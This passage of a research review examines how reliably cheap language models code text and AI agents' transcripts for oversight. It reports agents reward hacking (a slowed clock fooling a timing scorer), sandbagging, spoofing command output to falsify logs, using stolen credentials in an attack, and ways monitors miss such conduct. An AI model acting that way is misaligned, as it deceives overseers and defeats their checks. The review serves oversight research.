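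Marston and colleagues then tested 46 configurations of 20 models in April 2026. Each configuration coded every answer seven times, and the researchers used its most common label for each answer. By Krippendorff's cut-offs, 32 configurations were reliable, six were good enough for tentative conclusions, and eight were unreliable. The best, a version of Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an alpha of 0.922.

Most of the cheap models could rank in the top or bottom part of this list, depending on whether they reasoned before answering.

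| Model | Alpha, no reasoning setting | Alpha, best reasoning setting |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.890 | 0.899 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.664 | 0.899 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.672 | 0.876 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.733 | 0.868 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.606 | 0.815 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.302 | – |

Having the model reason before each label reduces the saving. Adding 500 tokens of reasoning per label would raise the cost of coding 50,000 short posts with Claude Haiku 5.5 from about $1.60 to $14. That is still cheap, but the increase would matter to an overseer with hundreds of millions of items to code.

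Alpha also made models that sometimes failed to answer look better than they were. When GPT-oss-20b, a small open model, went from medium to high reasoning, its alpha rose from 0.807 to 0.845, but the share of its labels that matched the reference fell from 83.2% to 79.9%. The two measures probably diverged because 6.4% of the model's answers at the high setting were unusable, and alpha treats those as missing data. A filter has to handle every transcript, so an overseer should count unusable answers as failures or send those transcripts to the reviewer.

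With reasoning on, Haiku 4.5 chose a need that was absent from the answer in 2.4% of labels and a real but secondary need in 14.9%. Some of these mistakes would matter a great deal to an aid agency. Under the codebook, an answer about a clinic turning someone away because of who they are counts as discrimination, but several models tended to choose the service that the person was denied. Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini, o4-mini and GPT-oss-20b all labelled fewer than 80% of the discrimination cases correctly, even with reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash and both Gemma models got more than 91% right. There were only 19 such answers, so the difference between the two groups comes from a few labels.

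Almost all of the 14 models that Marston and colleagues examined closely had trouble coding physical safety, but only three had trouble with medical treatment. People usually name an illness, but they often describe danger indirectly. Weaker models also reacted to single words, for example by coding answers that mentioned children as education. None of the 14 was strong at using the "other" category for needs that the codebook didn't cover. This is a problem for oversight because some of the most important cases may be kinds of misbehaviour that nobody thought to define.

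Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the interview answers, which may have made them tidier than real speech. Marston and two co-authors work at Kobo, which develops AI coding tools for humanitarian organisations. But the team reported all 46 results, and the people who made the reference labels did not help write the prompts.

### Which humans are the standard?

Nakamura and colleagues make the strongest claim in this literature, that recent models agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. The models they tested included Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini and several open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They divided their 14 political science tasks into two groups by how well three human coders agreed. In the group with higher agreement, alpha averaged 0.61 among the people and 0.47 to 0.64 between the people and each model except Mistral 7B. In the other group, it averaged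 0.28 among the people and 0.29 to 0.44 between the people and the same models.

Agreement among the human coders was low, falling below 0.667, Krippendorff's minimum for even tentative conclusions, on 11 of the 14 tasks. The coders were the three authors, all doctoral students in political science. They deliberately worked without training, pilot coding or discussion of difficult texts, so that they had the same information as the models. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that a trained team would probably have agreed more, so their result doesn't show that cheap models can match a trained team.

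Training can make a large difference to how closely human coders agree. In *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?*, Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2024) had two groups of three research assistants code customer-service messages by intent, using the same written guidelines. Agreement was a kappa of 0.61 among the assistants who had helped to develop the guidelines, compared with 0.23 among those who had only received them.

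On this task, every model that Cheng and colleagues tested agreed more with the second, less consistent group. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that the models and the untrained coders were making the same mistakes. They express the problem as a formula:

observed agreement = a × true accuracy + b + J

Here a and b depend on how often the reference labels are wrong, and J measures how much more often the model and the reference choose the same label than they would if their mistakes were unrelated. If the reference labels for a yes/no question have an error rate of e, a is 1 − 2e and b is e. Suppose the reference and the model are each right 90% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, J is 0 and they agree on 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 82% of texts. If they make the same mistakes, J is 0.18 and they agree on every text, though the model is still right on only 90% of them.

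The ambiguity that Nakamura and colleagues emphasise can't explain all of the disagreement between models and people. Haman cites a study by Goodall and colleagues (2026) in which models labelled ethnographic texts far too inaccurately to automate the work reliably, even for features on which human coders agreed strongly.

Coding quality is harder to judge for rare categories. In four of Nakamura and colleagues' tasks, fewer than 14% of the human labels were positive. The human coders agreed more than 85% of the time on these tasks, yet alpha stayed below 0.45, and with 100 texts a single changed label could move it substantially. At the 0.1% prevalence in the running example, a random sample of 100 transcripts would usually contain no true cases, so it couldn't be used to estimate the sensitivity of any coder, human or model.

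### Small local models and trained classifiers

Some overseers can't send transcripts to an outside company, or would rather run a small model on their own computers. Small models can work well for plain topics. *Size Matters(?)* reports on six models with fewer than 14 billion parameters that identified speeches about abortion or the economy in the German parliament, running on consumer hardware. Most achieved F1 scores between 0.7 and 0.9. They generally did better on abortion, perhaps because speakers who discuss it tend to use the word, whereas economic topics come up in many forms.

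The models also did better on older speeches than on recent ones. A researcher who used them to chart how often parliament discussed the economy could therefore mistake a change in the models' error rate for a change in how often the subject came up.

A small classifier trained for one task can beat a much larger model that works from a prompt. In *Are chatbots reliable text annotators?*, Kristensen-McLachlan, Canavan and colleagues (2025) compared ChatGPT and several open models with DistilBERT, a 2019 language model with about 66 million parameters, which they trained on labelled examples. DistilBERT generally did better than all of them on simple yes/no questions about tweets from US news media. Törnberg (2025), however, found that GPT-4 outperformed trained classifiers and expert coders on political social-media messages. GPT-4 was never a cheap model, so that result doesn't settle which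 cheap option is better.

A trained classifier needs labelled examples, which cost money if people make them. Some researchers have a strong model label the examples instead. Haman reports that Heseltine and Clemm von Hohenberg found that classifiers trained on GPT-4's labels of political text did about as well as those trained on human labels. Lu and Smith (2025) are more cautious, because a classifier can learn the labelling model's systematic mistakes along with the category. If the same model supplied the test labels, those mistakes would be counted as correct.

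### What to put in the prompt

Many researchers already have a codebook written for human coders. *Much Ado about Prompting* (Çelebi and Penczynski, 2026) tests whether such a codebook can be used directly as the prompt, with codebooks from three economics experiments. One separates promises from empty talk in players' chat messages. The other two grade how many steps of strategic thinking a message shows. A level-0 player ignores what others will do, a level-1 player responds to level-0 players, and so on. Most people know what a promise is, but these levels come from a particular theory.

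The table shows the share of labels that matched the human ones. The first figure in each cell is for a prompt with one-line definitions, and the second is for the full codebook with its worked examples.

| Model | Promises | Strategy, voting game | Strategy, coordination games |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 73.2% → 88.2% | 47.4% → 84.0% | 49.6% → 81.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 70.5% → 86.7% | 50.1% → 83.6% | 43.6% → 77.8% |
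| GPT-5.4 nano | 60.9% → 72.0% | 52.5% → 78.3% | 53.1% → 70.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 64.1% → 78.5% | 53.1% → 82.8% | 38.8% → 68.2% |

The 82–88% agreement with which Çelebi and Penczynski summarise their results applies only to GPT-5.4. The two small models reached between 68% and 83%. Even these figures may overstate agreement, because Çelebi and Penczynski scored the models only on messages that both human coders had labelled the same way.

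For the strategy tasks, the models needed the theory or the detailed rules spelled out. For promises, the written rules made little difference, but the 21 worked examples helped a lot. In oversight, too, the help a model needs will likely depend on the category. Most models probably have a usable idea of what an insult is, but a category such as "sandbagging" (deliberately underperforming on a test) needs a definition and examples, and possibly an explanation of why the distinction matters.

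But a longer prompt isn't always better for a small model. In the voting game, the small models did best with detailed category rules and little or no background. Nakamura and colleagues' clearer, more detailed codebook raised their human coders' alpha from 0.27 to 0.64, but Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B did worse with it. With a cheap model, it therefore makes sense to keep the rules and examples and cut the background first, then check whether the labels improve.

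Formatting matters much less. Çelebi and Penczynski tried headings, bullet lists, plain prose and instructions to act as an expert, and none of these helped reliably. They suggest rewording the prompt to test whether it is detailed enough, since labels that change with the wording point to gaps in the instructions. However, labels that stay the same could still be wrong.

Çelebi and Penczynski's results on reasoning are hard to reconcile with those of Marston and colleagues. Once GPT-5.4 had the full codebook, reasoning did not improve its coding on any of the three tasks. Reasoning still helped the small models on promises, but on the strategy tasks their gains disappeared when the prompt included worked examples. The two studies may differ because a refugee's answer often mentions several needs that the coder has to weigh against one another, while a short chat message leaves less to weigh.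 It may also matter that Marston and colleagues gave their models definitions and rules for resolving conflicts, whereas Çelebi and Penczynski could add worked examples. Examples are worth trying first, because they lengthened the prompt by only about 30–40% and on the strategy tasks usually helped far more than reasoning.

Cheng and colleagues describe a way to write better coding guidelines. Several people code a sample independently, discuss their disagreements and revise the guidelines, then repeat this with new texts until they agree well enough at the first attempt. On six tasks, GPT-4o's kappa with the human labels was 0.1 to 0.5 higher with the refined guidelines than with guidelines written in one go. Part of that gain arises because the people who made the reference labels also used the refined guidelines. The comparison is reasonable if those guidelines define what the researcher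 wants to measure, but it doesn't show that they define the concept better than the unrefined ones.

Kappa also varied with the form of the question in Cheng and colleagues' tests. Across seven models, it was 0.82 to 0.94 for sentiment but only 0.19 to 0.55 on three tasks in which a text could have several labels at once. It was also low, at 0.31 to 0.47, for separating hate speech, fear speech and normal posts on the social network Gab, the closest of these tasks to content moderation. Most of the models date from 2024 or early 2025, so newer ones may do better. *Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026) also found that performance depended on the combination of prompt, task and model, and recommended validating each use separately.

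### Why good scores may not carry over to oversight

Suppose a cheap model correctly labelled every post in the evenly divided half of ContentBench, including the 400 that aren't sarcastic. It would have raised no false alarms about sarcasm in 400 tries. When there are no errors in n independent tries, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3/n, which here is 0.75%. At that rate, a filter run on the million transcripts in the running example would raise about 7,500 false alarms and catch at most 1,000 true cases, so nearly nine in ten flags would be wrong. To rule out a false-alarm rate above 0.1%, an overseer would need to test the model on about 3,000 harmless items from the traffic the filter will see, and the model would have to label them all correctly.

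These studies also used short texts. ContentBench's posts run to about 80 words, and Çelebi and Penczynski used chat messages. An agent's log can be a thousand times longer, and the relevant behaviour may take up only one line. A model that labels short texts well may still overlook that line.

The newest cheap models, such as Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, came out after these tests and could well do better on all of them, so some of the failures above may already be out of date. But this needs to be checked, because in ContentBench a newer model from a leading company (GPT-5 Nano) did worse than many older ones.

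The people in these texts also had no reason to hide anything from a coder. ContentBench's hard sarcasm comes closest to deliberate deception, because the models that wrote it were told to fool other language models. Like a misleading progress report from an AI agent, it uses positive wording that the facts don't support. A model that misses such sarcasm seems a bad choice for reading agents' reports, but one that catches it might still miss a deception that it could detect only by checking what the agent said against what it did.

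## How well do cheap models code the behaviour of AI systems?

A coder can usually check a progress report against the agent's transcript, which records the commands the agent ran, their output, and often the reasoning the model wrote before each step. But the relevant part is hard to find. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 logs from safety tests, many of them dozens of pages long.

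Overseers often cut a log into chunks and have the coder judge each chunk separately, which gives the coder more chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose a log has 20 chunks, a flag on any chunk flags the whole log, and the errors are independent. A coder that wrongly flags 5% of harmless chunks would then flag 64% of harmless logs (1 − 0.95²⁰). To wrongly flag only 5% of harmless logs, it would have to wrongly flag only about one harmless chunk in 390. Splitting a log also separates passages that make sense only together, such as a rule on the first page and a breach of it on the fortieth.

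The content is also harder to code. In one log from METR's *MALT* (2025), a dataset of agent transcripts, an agent had to speed up a script that trains a model. It skipped the training and linked the existing reference model in place of a newly trained one, and noted in the code that this guaranteed a minimal difference between the two. A coder who doesn't realise that the task still required training will mistake this for a clever optimisation. The only commentary in the log comes from the agent, which presents the cheat as a good idea.

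### METR's test of AI monitors

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had been using language models to look for cheating in its own tests but had no good way to check how well they did, so it built MALT, a dataset with trusted labels. MALT contains 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks. METR concentrated on sandbagging and on reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by exploiting the test instead of doing the task.

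| Transcripts in MALT | Number |
|---|---:|
| Reward hacking, unprompted | 103 |
| Giving up with ample resources left, unprompted | 32 |
| Reasoning about the task itself, unprompted | 15 |
| Other behaviour, such as noticing the test, unprompted | 34 |
| Sandbagging and similar behaviour, on instruction | 1,505 |
| Harmless, reviewed by people | 1,014 |
| Presumed harmless, not reviewed | 8,229 |

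(Some transcripts have more than one label, so the rows add up to slightly more than the total.)

METR expects about 6% of the labels in the last row to be wrong, or roughly 490 transcripts, which is more than twice the number of unprompted examples in the whole dataset. Even a monitor that made no mistakes would therefore appear to raise false alarms on about 6% of this group. For this reason, METR tested its monitors only on transcripts that people had reviewed.

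The sandbagging examples are artificial, because METR looked for natural ones and didn't find any. It instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks, refuse them on a pretext or imitate a weaker model. Claude kept mentioning these instructions in its reasoning, so METR had a second model edit the mentions out, changing "Since I'm supposed to sabotage this task" to "I want to sabotage this task". METR edited the reasoning from harmless runs in the same way, so that a monitor couldn't recognise sandbagging by signs of editing. But a monitor that reads "I want to sabotage this task" can detect the sandbagging with little understanding of the code. METR acknowledges that many of the prompted examples are obvious.

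The monitors read each transcript in chunks, with the first five messages repeated at the start of every chunk as a reminder of the task. They gave a score from 0 to 10 and a reason. METR summarised the results using AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen true case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1. The best monitors reached 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging.

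AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including ones that would produce too many false alarms for reviewers to check. METR estimated that its staff could handle false alarms on about 5% of harmless runs during an evaluation. At that rate, its best monitors caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging. The reward hacking figure is based on only 103 examples and has a 95% interval of roughly 79% to 92%. Smaller and older monitors did worse. The AUROC of o4-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, was between 0.79 and 0.89. Monitors based on Claude also did rather poorly. METR suspects this was because it used the same prompt for every model and made little effort to improve it.

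Some of the missed cases were obvious. An agent that had to speed up a piece of code replaced the computer's clock with one that ran at a thousandth of the normal speed, so that the scorer would measure a thousandth of the real running time. In a code comment, the agent called this a "tiny performance trick". The monitor, o4-mini, gave the transcript a score of 0 and said that the agent had made valid improvements without "mocking timers", although the agent had done just that. The reason given for a label can be as wrong as the label, but in this case a reviewer could tell from it what to check.

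The monitors also gave few scores between 0 and 10. If nearly every score is 0 or 10, lowering the threshold from 7 to 3 flags almost the same transcripts, so an overseer who wants to catch more cases may not be able to do so by changing the threshold. GPT-5, the best monitor overall, spread its scores more widely than o4-mini.

When METR hid the agents' reasoning, the monitors caught reward hacking about as well as before but were worse at catching sandbagging. Cheating leaves traces in the code, whereas an intention to fail may appear only in the reasoning. Leaving the reasoning out of the prompt to cut costs may therefore hurt detection of some behaviours much more than others. Rewriting the reasoning to be shorter, vaguer, partly in other languages or full of digressions hardly affected the monitors' performance.

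MALT probably overstates how well monitors would perform on real traffic. METR found the natural cases of reward hacking by looking for unusual scores, searching for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", and using some automated classification. A subtle hack that produced an ordinary score could escape all of these, so monitors would not be tested on it. In its main results, METR also compared each behaviour only with harmless runs, and telling sandbagging apart from other kinds of misbehaviour is harder.

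The mix of cases in MALT also makes the monitors look better than they are. MALT has more prompted sandbagging runs than reviewed harmless ones, so a monitor that catches 78% of the sandbagging runs and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones has a precision of about 96%. With the mix of cases in the running example, the same monitor's precision would be 1.5%.

### Newer models and the same false alarms

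A year later, *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) repeated METR's tests with five models as auditors: GPT-5, its smallest version GPT-5 nano, and the newer GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The strongest auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging, with false alarms on 5% of harmless transcripts. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news summary of the pilot, reports 98% for GPT-5 on reward hacking and a range of 71–81% for sandbagging.

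GPT-5 was also METR's best monitor, but METR's highest figure for reward hacking was 87%. The difference may be due to the two teams using different transcripts, since METR published only 7,179 of the 10,919. There are so few natural examples that about ten cases are enough to account for it. The 98% figure is not a reliable estimate of the rate a new user of GPT-5 would get.

 The headline results also describe the strongest auditors, so they say little about what GPT-5 nano could do.

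Hall and Thompson tried two stronger models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, and both refused to code the logs. A different prompt might have worked, but they kept close to METR's wording so that the results would be comparable. An overseer who switches to a different model could also get refusals, and would have to avoid mistaking the missing labels for a sign that the transcripts are harmless.

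Hall and Thompson found that trying harder to catch every real problem left them with more false alarms to review. OpenTools reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. Reviewers could manage that, but the ratio depends on how common misbehaviour is. If the auditor wrongly flags 5% of harmless transcripts, a ratio of three to two implies that around 3–4% of all transcripts contain misbehaviour. If misbehaviour were rarer, there would be far more false alarms for each real catch.

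Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested don't seem feasible where it is very important to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for assessing how common bad behaviour is on average. The first half of this follows directly from the results. The second half holds for common behaviour more than for rare behaviour. Take an auditor that catches 80% of cases and wrongly flags 5% of harmless transcripts:

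| True share of misbehaviour | Share the auditor flags |
|---:|---:|
| 20% | 20.0% |
| 10% | 12.5% |
| 1% | 5.8% |
| 0.1% | 5.1% |

In the first two rows, an overseer could easily see from the raw counts that one model misbehaves much more than the other. In the last two rows, the true rates differ tenfold, but the flagged rates differ by less than one percentage point. Most of the serious misbehaviour that overseers worry about presumably occurs at rates closer to those at the bottom of the table.

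### OpenAI's layered monitor

*How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how OpenAI deals with the cost of reading by monitoring its internal agents with several layers in sequence. Layer 0 uses activation probes, Layer 1 a model-based reviewer, Layer 2 an investigative agent and Layer 3 an automated investigation, and people respond at the end.

The probes are the cheapest coders in this section. As *AI Safety at the Frontier* explains, they cost almost nothing to run because the monitored model has already computed the numbers they read, while a separate classifier as capable as that model could double the cost of running it. *Rogue AI agents* notes that OpenAI's probes check the model's internal activity at every token it produces and escalate anything concerning. (Anthropic also uses separate classifiers to guard its strongest models.)

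OpenAI also sends a random 5% of unflagged activity for closer review, in order to catch some of the cases the earlier monitors missed. In the running example, that sample would be about 47,000 transcripts, almost as many as the filter flagged, and would contain only about five of the 100 missed cases. It is therefore more useful for estimating how many cases the filter misses than for finding them.

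OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, among other methods, and these tests offer a rare comparison of a cheap model with more expensive ones from the same family. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes Sol as the flagship, Terra as a capable lower-cost option and Luna as the fastest and most cost-efficient. According to the Japanese news site Gigazine, Luna detected 20.4% of the cases, Terra 63.4% and Sol 79.6%.

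If those rates carried over to the 1,000 true cases in the running example, Luna would miss 796 and Sol 204. This gap is much wider than the one between the best cheap models and the reference labels on ordinary text. It also fits an earlier OpenAI finding that more capable models are better at detecting misaligned behaviour in conversations.

Luna's figure probably understates its ability, because OpenAI had tuned the prompt for Sol. Small models sometimes need different instructions from large ones, as Çelebi and Penczynski found with their strategy games. To compare the three models fairly, an overseer would have to tune a prompt for each and set them all to the same false-alarm rate. A better prompt alone seems unlikely to raise Luna's figure from 20% to 80%, but it might bring it closer to Terra's. The newer GPT-6 Luna may also do better. Until someone tests that, the result is a good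 reason not to rely on a model of Luna's class alone to select which agent transcripts anyone else will read.

### When strong models do the coding

Even the flagship can code agents' behaviour poorly. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three investigators tried to work out what had happened from about 1,300 transcripts and a message board with about 1.2 million entries. They had six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the material.

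The investigation used about $400,000 of API credits. Hall and Thompson say the transcripts often ran to millions of tokens. If they averaged two million, reading all 1,300 once would cost about $21,000 with Claude Fable 5.2 and about $260 with Claude Haiku 5.5, provided the chunks were short enough for Haiku's lowest price. A single reading is therefore affordable even with an expensive model. An investigation costs more because each new question may require reading everything again, and a cheap model would be most tempting for those repeated readings.

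METR called its AI analysts "often-unreliable", and some of their mistakes are familiar from content analysis. The classifier that sorted messages on the board had particular trouble telling attempts to trick the test's automated scorer from attempts to tamper with logs. METR merged the two categories, which made the counts more trustworthy but meant they no longer showed how common each kind of attempt was.

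Another problem was how strictly to read a category. A classifier found that at least 20% of the agents had expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. METR thinks it applied the category too narrowly, since earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%. Those estimates also counted some other kinds of scorer tampering, so the two figures partly measure different things and neither is simply wrong. Still, a reader who saw only one figure would get a very different impression of the agents from a reader who saw only the other.

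The agents also falsified the record that the coder reads, which people who write posts or answer interview questions can't do. Some agents broke into the system that ran their commands, so that the transcript showed one command while the computer carried out another. In one test, the log shows a command that should have printed "REAL", followed by the output "SPOOFTEST". A search with GPT-5.6 Sol found clear signs of such spoofing in 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. METR knows that the search missed some cases, including spoofing by the agent that had started the main message board.

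The spoofing that METR saw was small in scale and easy to recognise once found. More elaborate spoofing would be harder to detect, so the 7% is a minimum. The agents had to set up the spoofing with actions that remain visible in the transcript. A coder that reads in chunks could still miss it, because the setup may be in one chunk and the false output in another, where it looks normal.

The analysts also tended to take the agents' side. Hall and Thompson quote METR's warning that GPT-5.6 Sol "would often uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reviewing. For example, one agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, under a harmless-sounding description. The analyst that wrote this up didn't make clear that the agent's action was malicious and deceptive. A second analyst suggested that the first might have overstated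 the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

The investigators saw no evidence that the analysts were lying, but they weren't prepared for that possibility. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models in the experiments that led to the attack, so a bias in favour of the agents may have come from what it had in common with them. The bias could also arise in any model that reads hundreds of pages of an agent justifying its actions. A coder from another company might help with the first cause but not the second.

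Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who did most of the transcript analysis, semi-jokingly called the investigation a "slop-vestigation" because the team relied so heavily on AI. The AI analysts were about as capable as the agents they studied. A cheap model would be less capable than the agents, and there is little reason to expect it to be harder to persuade than the analysts were.

Better instructions can help. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used Claude Fable to turn an intuitive description of each behaviour into a codebook with a definition, a decision procedure and worked examples, which the researchers then revised by hand. The codebook includes criteria for severe cases and a "tough call" label for difficult transcripts. The researchers tried it on 100 random runs, read cases that the coder had called severe, and rewrote the rules where the labels looked wrong.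 Checking severe flags mainly corrects false alarms, but they also compared the labels with a small set they had coded by hand, which can reveal missed cases.

### Patterns across many transcripts

Some misbehaviour may not be visible in any single transcript, however well the coder reads it. Suppose a model could solve 700 of 1,000 safety-research tasks but deliberately fails 100 of them. The overseer then has 400 logs of failed tasks, 300 from honest failures and 100 from deliberate ones. If the model imitates ordinary mistakes and keeps its intentions out of its reasoning, a coder has no basis for telling the two kinds apart.

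The model's overall success rate reveals the sandbagging. If the model were trying, its success rate would rarely fall outside 67% to 73% by chance, so 60% would stand out clearly. But the overseer needs to know that 70% was possible, perhaps from similar tasks or the results of comparable models. METR likewise says that real sandbagging may look harmless in one transcript and become apparent only from trends across tasks and evaluations.

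OpenAI has acknowledged this weakness. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, as quoted by the AI publication Transformer, it wrote of covert sandbagging that "we would likely be unable to catch it". Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, was "very worried" in September 2026 that Astra was sandbagging on safety tasks it didn't like. In November, OpenAI reported underperformance that its monitors had not flagged. A monitor that looks for signs of bad intent in each transcript can work as designed and still miss a model that simply does worse than it could.

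Cheap coders could be useful here if overseers used them to label whether an agent gave up with plenty of resources left, rather than whether it was sandbagging. Giving up is much easier to judge, and MALT includes it as a label even though the reason is often innocent. Suppose a cheap model found it in 40 of 1,000 ordinary transcripts and in 90 of 1,000 transcripts from safety research. No single transcript would prove sandbagging, but the difference would be far larger than chance would produce. Harder tasks could still explain it, as could a coder that makes more mistakes on safety research. An overseer can only investigate these possibilities if the pipeline keeps a label for every transcript, including the ones the filter discards.

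## What happens when a cheap filter feeds a stronger reviewer?

A reviewer who sees only the transcripts the filter passes on can correct its false alarms but not its misses, however good the reviewer is. Keeping a label for every transcript doesn't change this, because the reviewer still doesn't read the discarded ones.

Doctors have the same problem, because they often give a cheap test first and an expensive one only to patients who test positive. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, point out that patients missed by the first test never get the second, so a sequence with a weak first test will miss many patients even if the second test is very sensitive. The arithmetic medical statisticians use for these sequences applies directly to filters and reviewers.

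### How errors combine in sequence

Suppose the filter in the running example passes its flagged transcripts to a reviewer with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, and that the reviewer's errors are independent of the filter's. The reviewer correctly confirms 90% of the 900 true cases it receives and wrongly confirms 1% of the 49,950 harmless transcripts.

| | True cases | Harmless | Precision |
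|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All transcripts | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| Filter flags | 900 | 49,950 | 1.8% |
| Reviewer confirms | 810 | 500 | 62% |

The general formulas, which *Time for a diagnostic sea-change* gives in an equivalent form for disease testing, are:

overall sensitivity = sensitivity₁ × sensitivity₂

overall specificity = 1 − (1 − specificity₁) × (1 − specificity₂)

Here they come to 81% and 99.95%. Each extra stage removes most of the remaining false alarms, which greatly improves precision, but it also loses some true cases. For this reason, *Time for a diagnostic sea-change* describes putting a highly sensitive test first and a highly specific one second.

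The pipeline loses 190 true cases, of which the filter discards 100 and the reviewer rejects 90. The 90 are easier to recover because they are among about 50,000 transcripts that a second reviewer could reread, while the other 100 are scattered among the 949,150 that the filter discarded.

No reviewer can raise the overall sensitivity above the filter's. Even a perfect reviewer would find only 900 of the 1,000 cases here, and far fewer behind a filter as weak as GPT-5.6 Luna was in OpenAI's test. Long pipelines lose cases at every stage. Four stages, each with a sensitivity of 90% and independent errors, would keep 656 of the 1,000.

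### When the two stages make the same mistakes

These figures assume that the errors are independent given the truth. This means that if the filter has missed a true case, the reviewer is no more likely than usual to miss it too. That is rarely quite right, since a blatant case is easy for both stages and a subtle one is hard for both. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of blood tests for a disease of sheep, adds a term for the overlap:

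overall sensitivity = sensitivity₁ × sensitivity₂ + c

The covariance c measures how much more often both tests catch the same case than independence predicts. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* gives its upper limit as the lower of the two sensitivities minus their product. In the running example that limit is 0.90 − 0.81 = 0.09, so overall sensitivity is at most 0.81 + 0.09, or 90%. It is at least 80%, because each stage alone would miss 100 of the 1,000 cases and together they can miss at most 200.

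At 90%, the reviewer would recognise every true case the filter sent it and none of those the filter discarded, so filtering loses no additional cases. At 80%, the reviewer would have caught all 100 of the discarded cases, but it misses 100 others. An overseer can't tell these situations apart from the flagged transcripts. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* notes that when two tests tend to agree, the second is more sensitive among people who tested positive on the first and less sensitive among the rest. The 90% case is the extreme form of this pattern.

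Overlapping errors lower precision much more when they are false alarms. If the reviewer read all 999,000 harmless transcripts, its specificity of 99% would give 9,990 false alarms. With independent errors, the filter would pass on only 5% of those, or about 500. But some transcripts, such as those of an agent legitimately testing a company's security, may confuse both stages. In the worst case, the filter passes on all 9,990. Precision is then about 8% instead of 62%, even if the reviewer confirms all 900 true cases.

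So the 62% is much less certain than the 81%. An overseer should measure the reviewer's specificity on transcripts that the filter has flagged, because a figure from ordinary traffic could be far too high.

Real data from Fanshawe and colleagues show how large the overlap in errors can be. In Oxford, 1,309 patients took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. Among the 1,299 without cancer, the first test raised 129 false alarms and the second 111. If the errors had been independent, about 11 patients would have had a false alarm both times, but 63 did. Of the ten patients with cancer, both tests caught eight, both missed one, and only the first caught the remaining one.

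Ten patients are too few to say much about sensitivity, but the false alarms clearly weren't independent. This is an extreme case because both stages were the same test, but a filter and a reviewer from the same model family might also share enough errors to be a problem for oversight.

### Where to set the threshold

An overseer who wants to lose fewer cases can lower the filter's threshold and pay for more reviewing. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, which Anthropic published in 2025, calculate the cost as follows:

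total cost = first-stage cost + share passed on × second-stage cost

The table applies this to the million transcripts, with Claude Haiku 5.5 as the filter and Claude Fable 5.2 as the reviewer. At 2,500 tokens per transcript, reading everything once costs $250 with Haiku and $20,000 with Fable. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity at a rate that depends on the filter. The table assumes the filter's scores for true cases and harmless transcripts follow two bell curves of equal width, which match the running example in the second row. The last two columns assume independent errors.

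| Harmless transcripts the filter flags | Total cost | Cases the filter misses | Cases the reviewer confirms | Final false alarms |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | $464 | 274 | 653 | 100 |
| 5% | $1,267 | 100 | 810 | 500 |
| 10% | $2,267 | 50 | 855 | 999 |
| 20% | $4,266 | 19 | 883 | 1,998 |
| 50% | $10,260 | 2 | 898 | 4,995 |
| No filter | $20,000 | 0 | 900 | 9,990 |

Going from 5% to 10% halves the filter's misses for an extra $1,000, or $20 for each additional true case that reaches the reviewer. Going from 20% to 50% costs about $350 per additional case. Whether that is worth it depends on what a missed case could lead to, and $350 seems cheap when the case is an agent sabotaging its own monitoring.

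Human reviewers are much more expensive. At five minutes per transcript, moving the filter from the 5% setting to the 10% setting would add more than 4,000 hours of reading. This is a good reason to put a strong model between the cheap filter and the human reviewers. At the 10% setting, they would then read 1,854 transcripts instead of about 100,000.

*CascadeFilter* (2026), which optimises thresholds for a three-stage pipeline, notes that calculating the modelled cost doesn't require the strongest model's labels, but checking the result does. An overseer on a tight budget therefore sees the saving from a higher threshold immediately, but finds the missed cases only by looking for them.

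In that pipeline, a small model first reads extracted passages, then the full document if it is unsure, and a large model reads only the documents the small model is still unsure about. The first confidence threshold determines how many full documents the small model reads, and both thresholds determine how many the large model reads. This could save a lot when reviewing agents' logs, but it would be risky if the extracted passages left out the one line that mattered.

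A threshold that works for one category may fail for another. In *Cascadeability and the Realization Gap*, Hou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested four such systems on ten tasks, using small models from the Qwen and Gemma families to reduce the work of larger ones. The small models tended to be overconfident, by amounts that varied from task to task, so Hou and colleagues recommend resetting the thresholds for each task.

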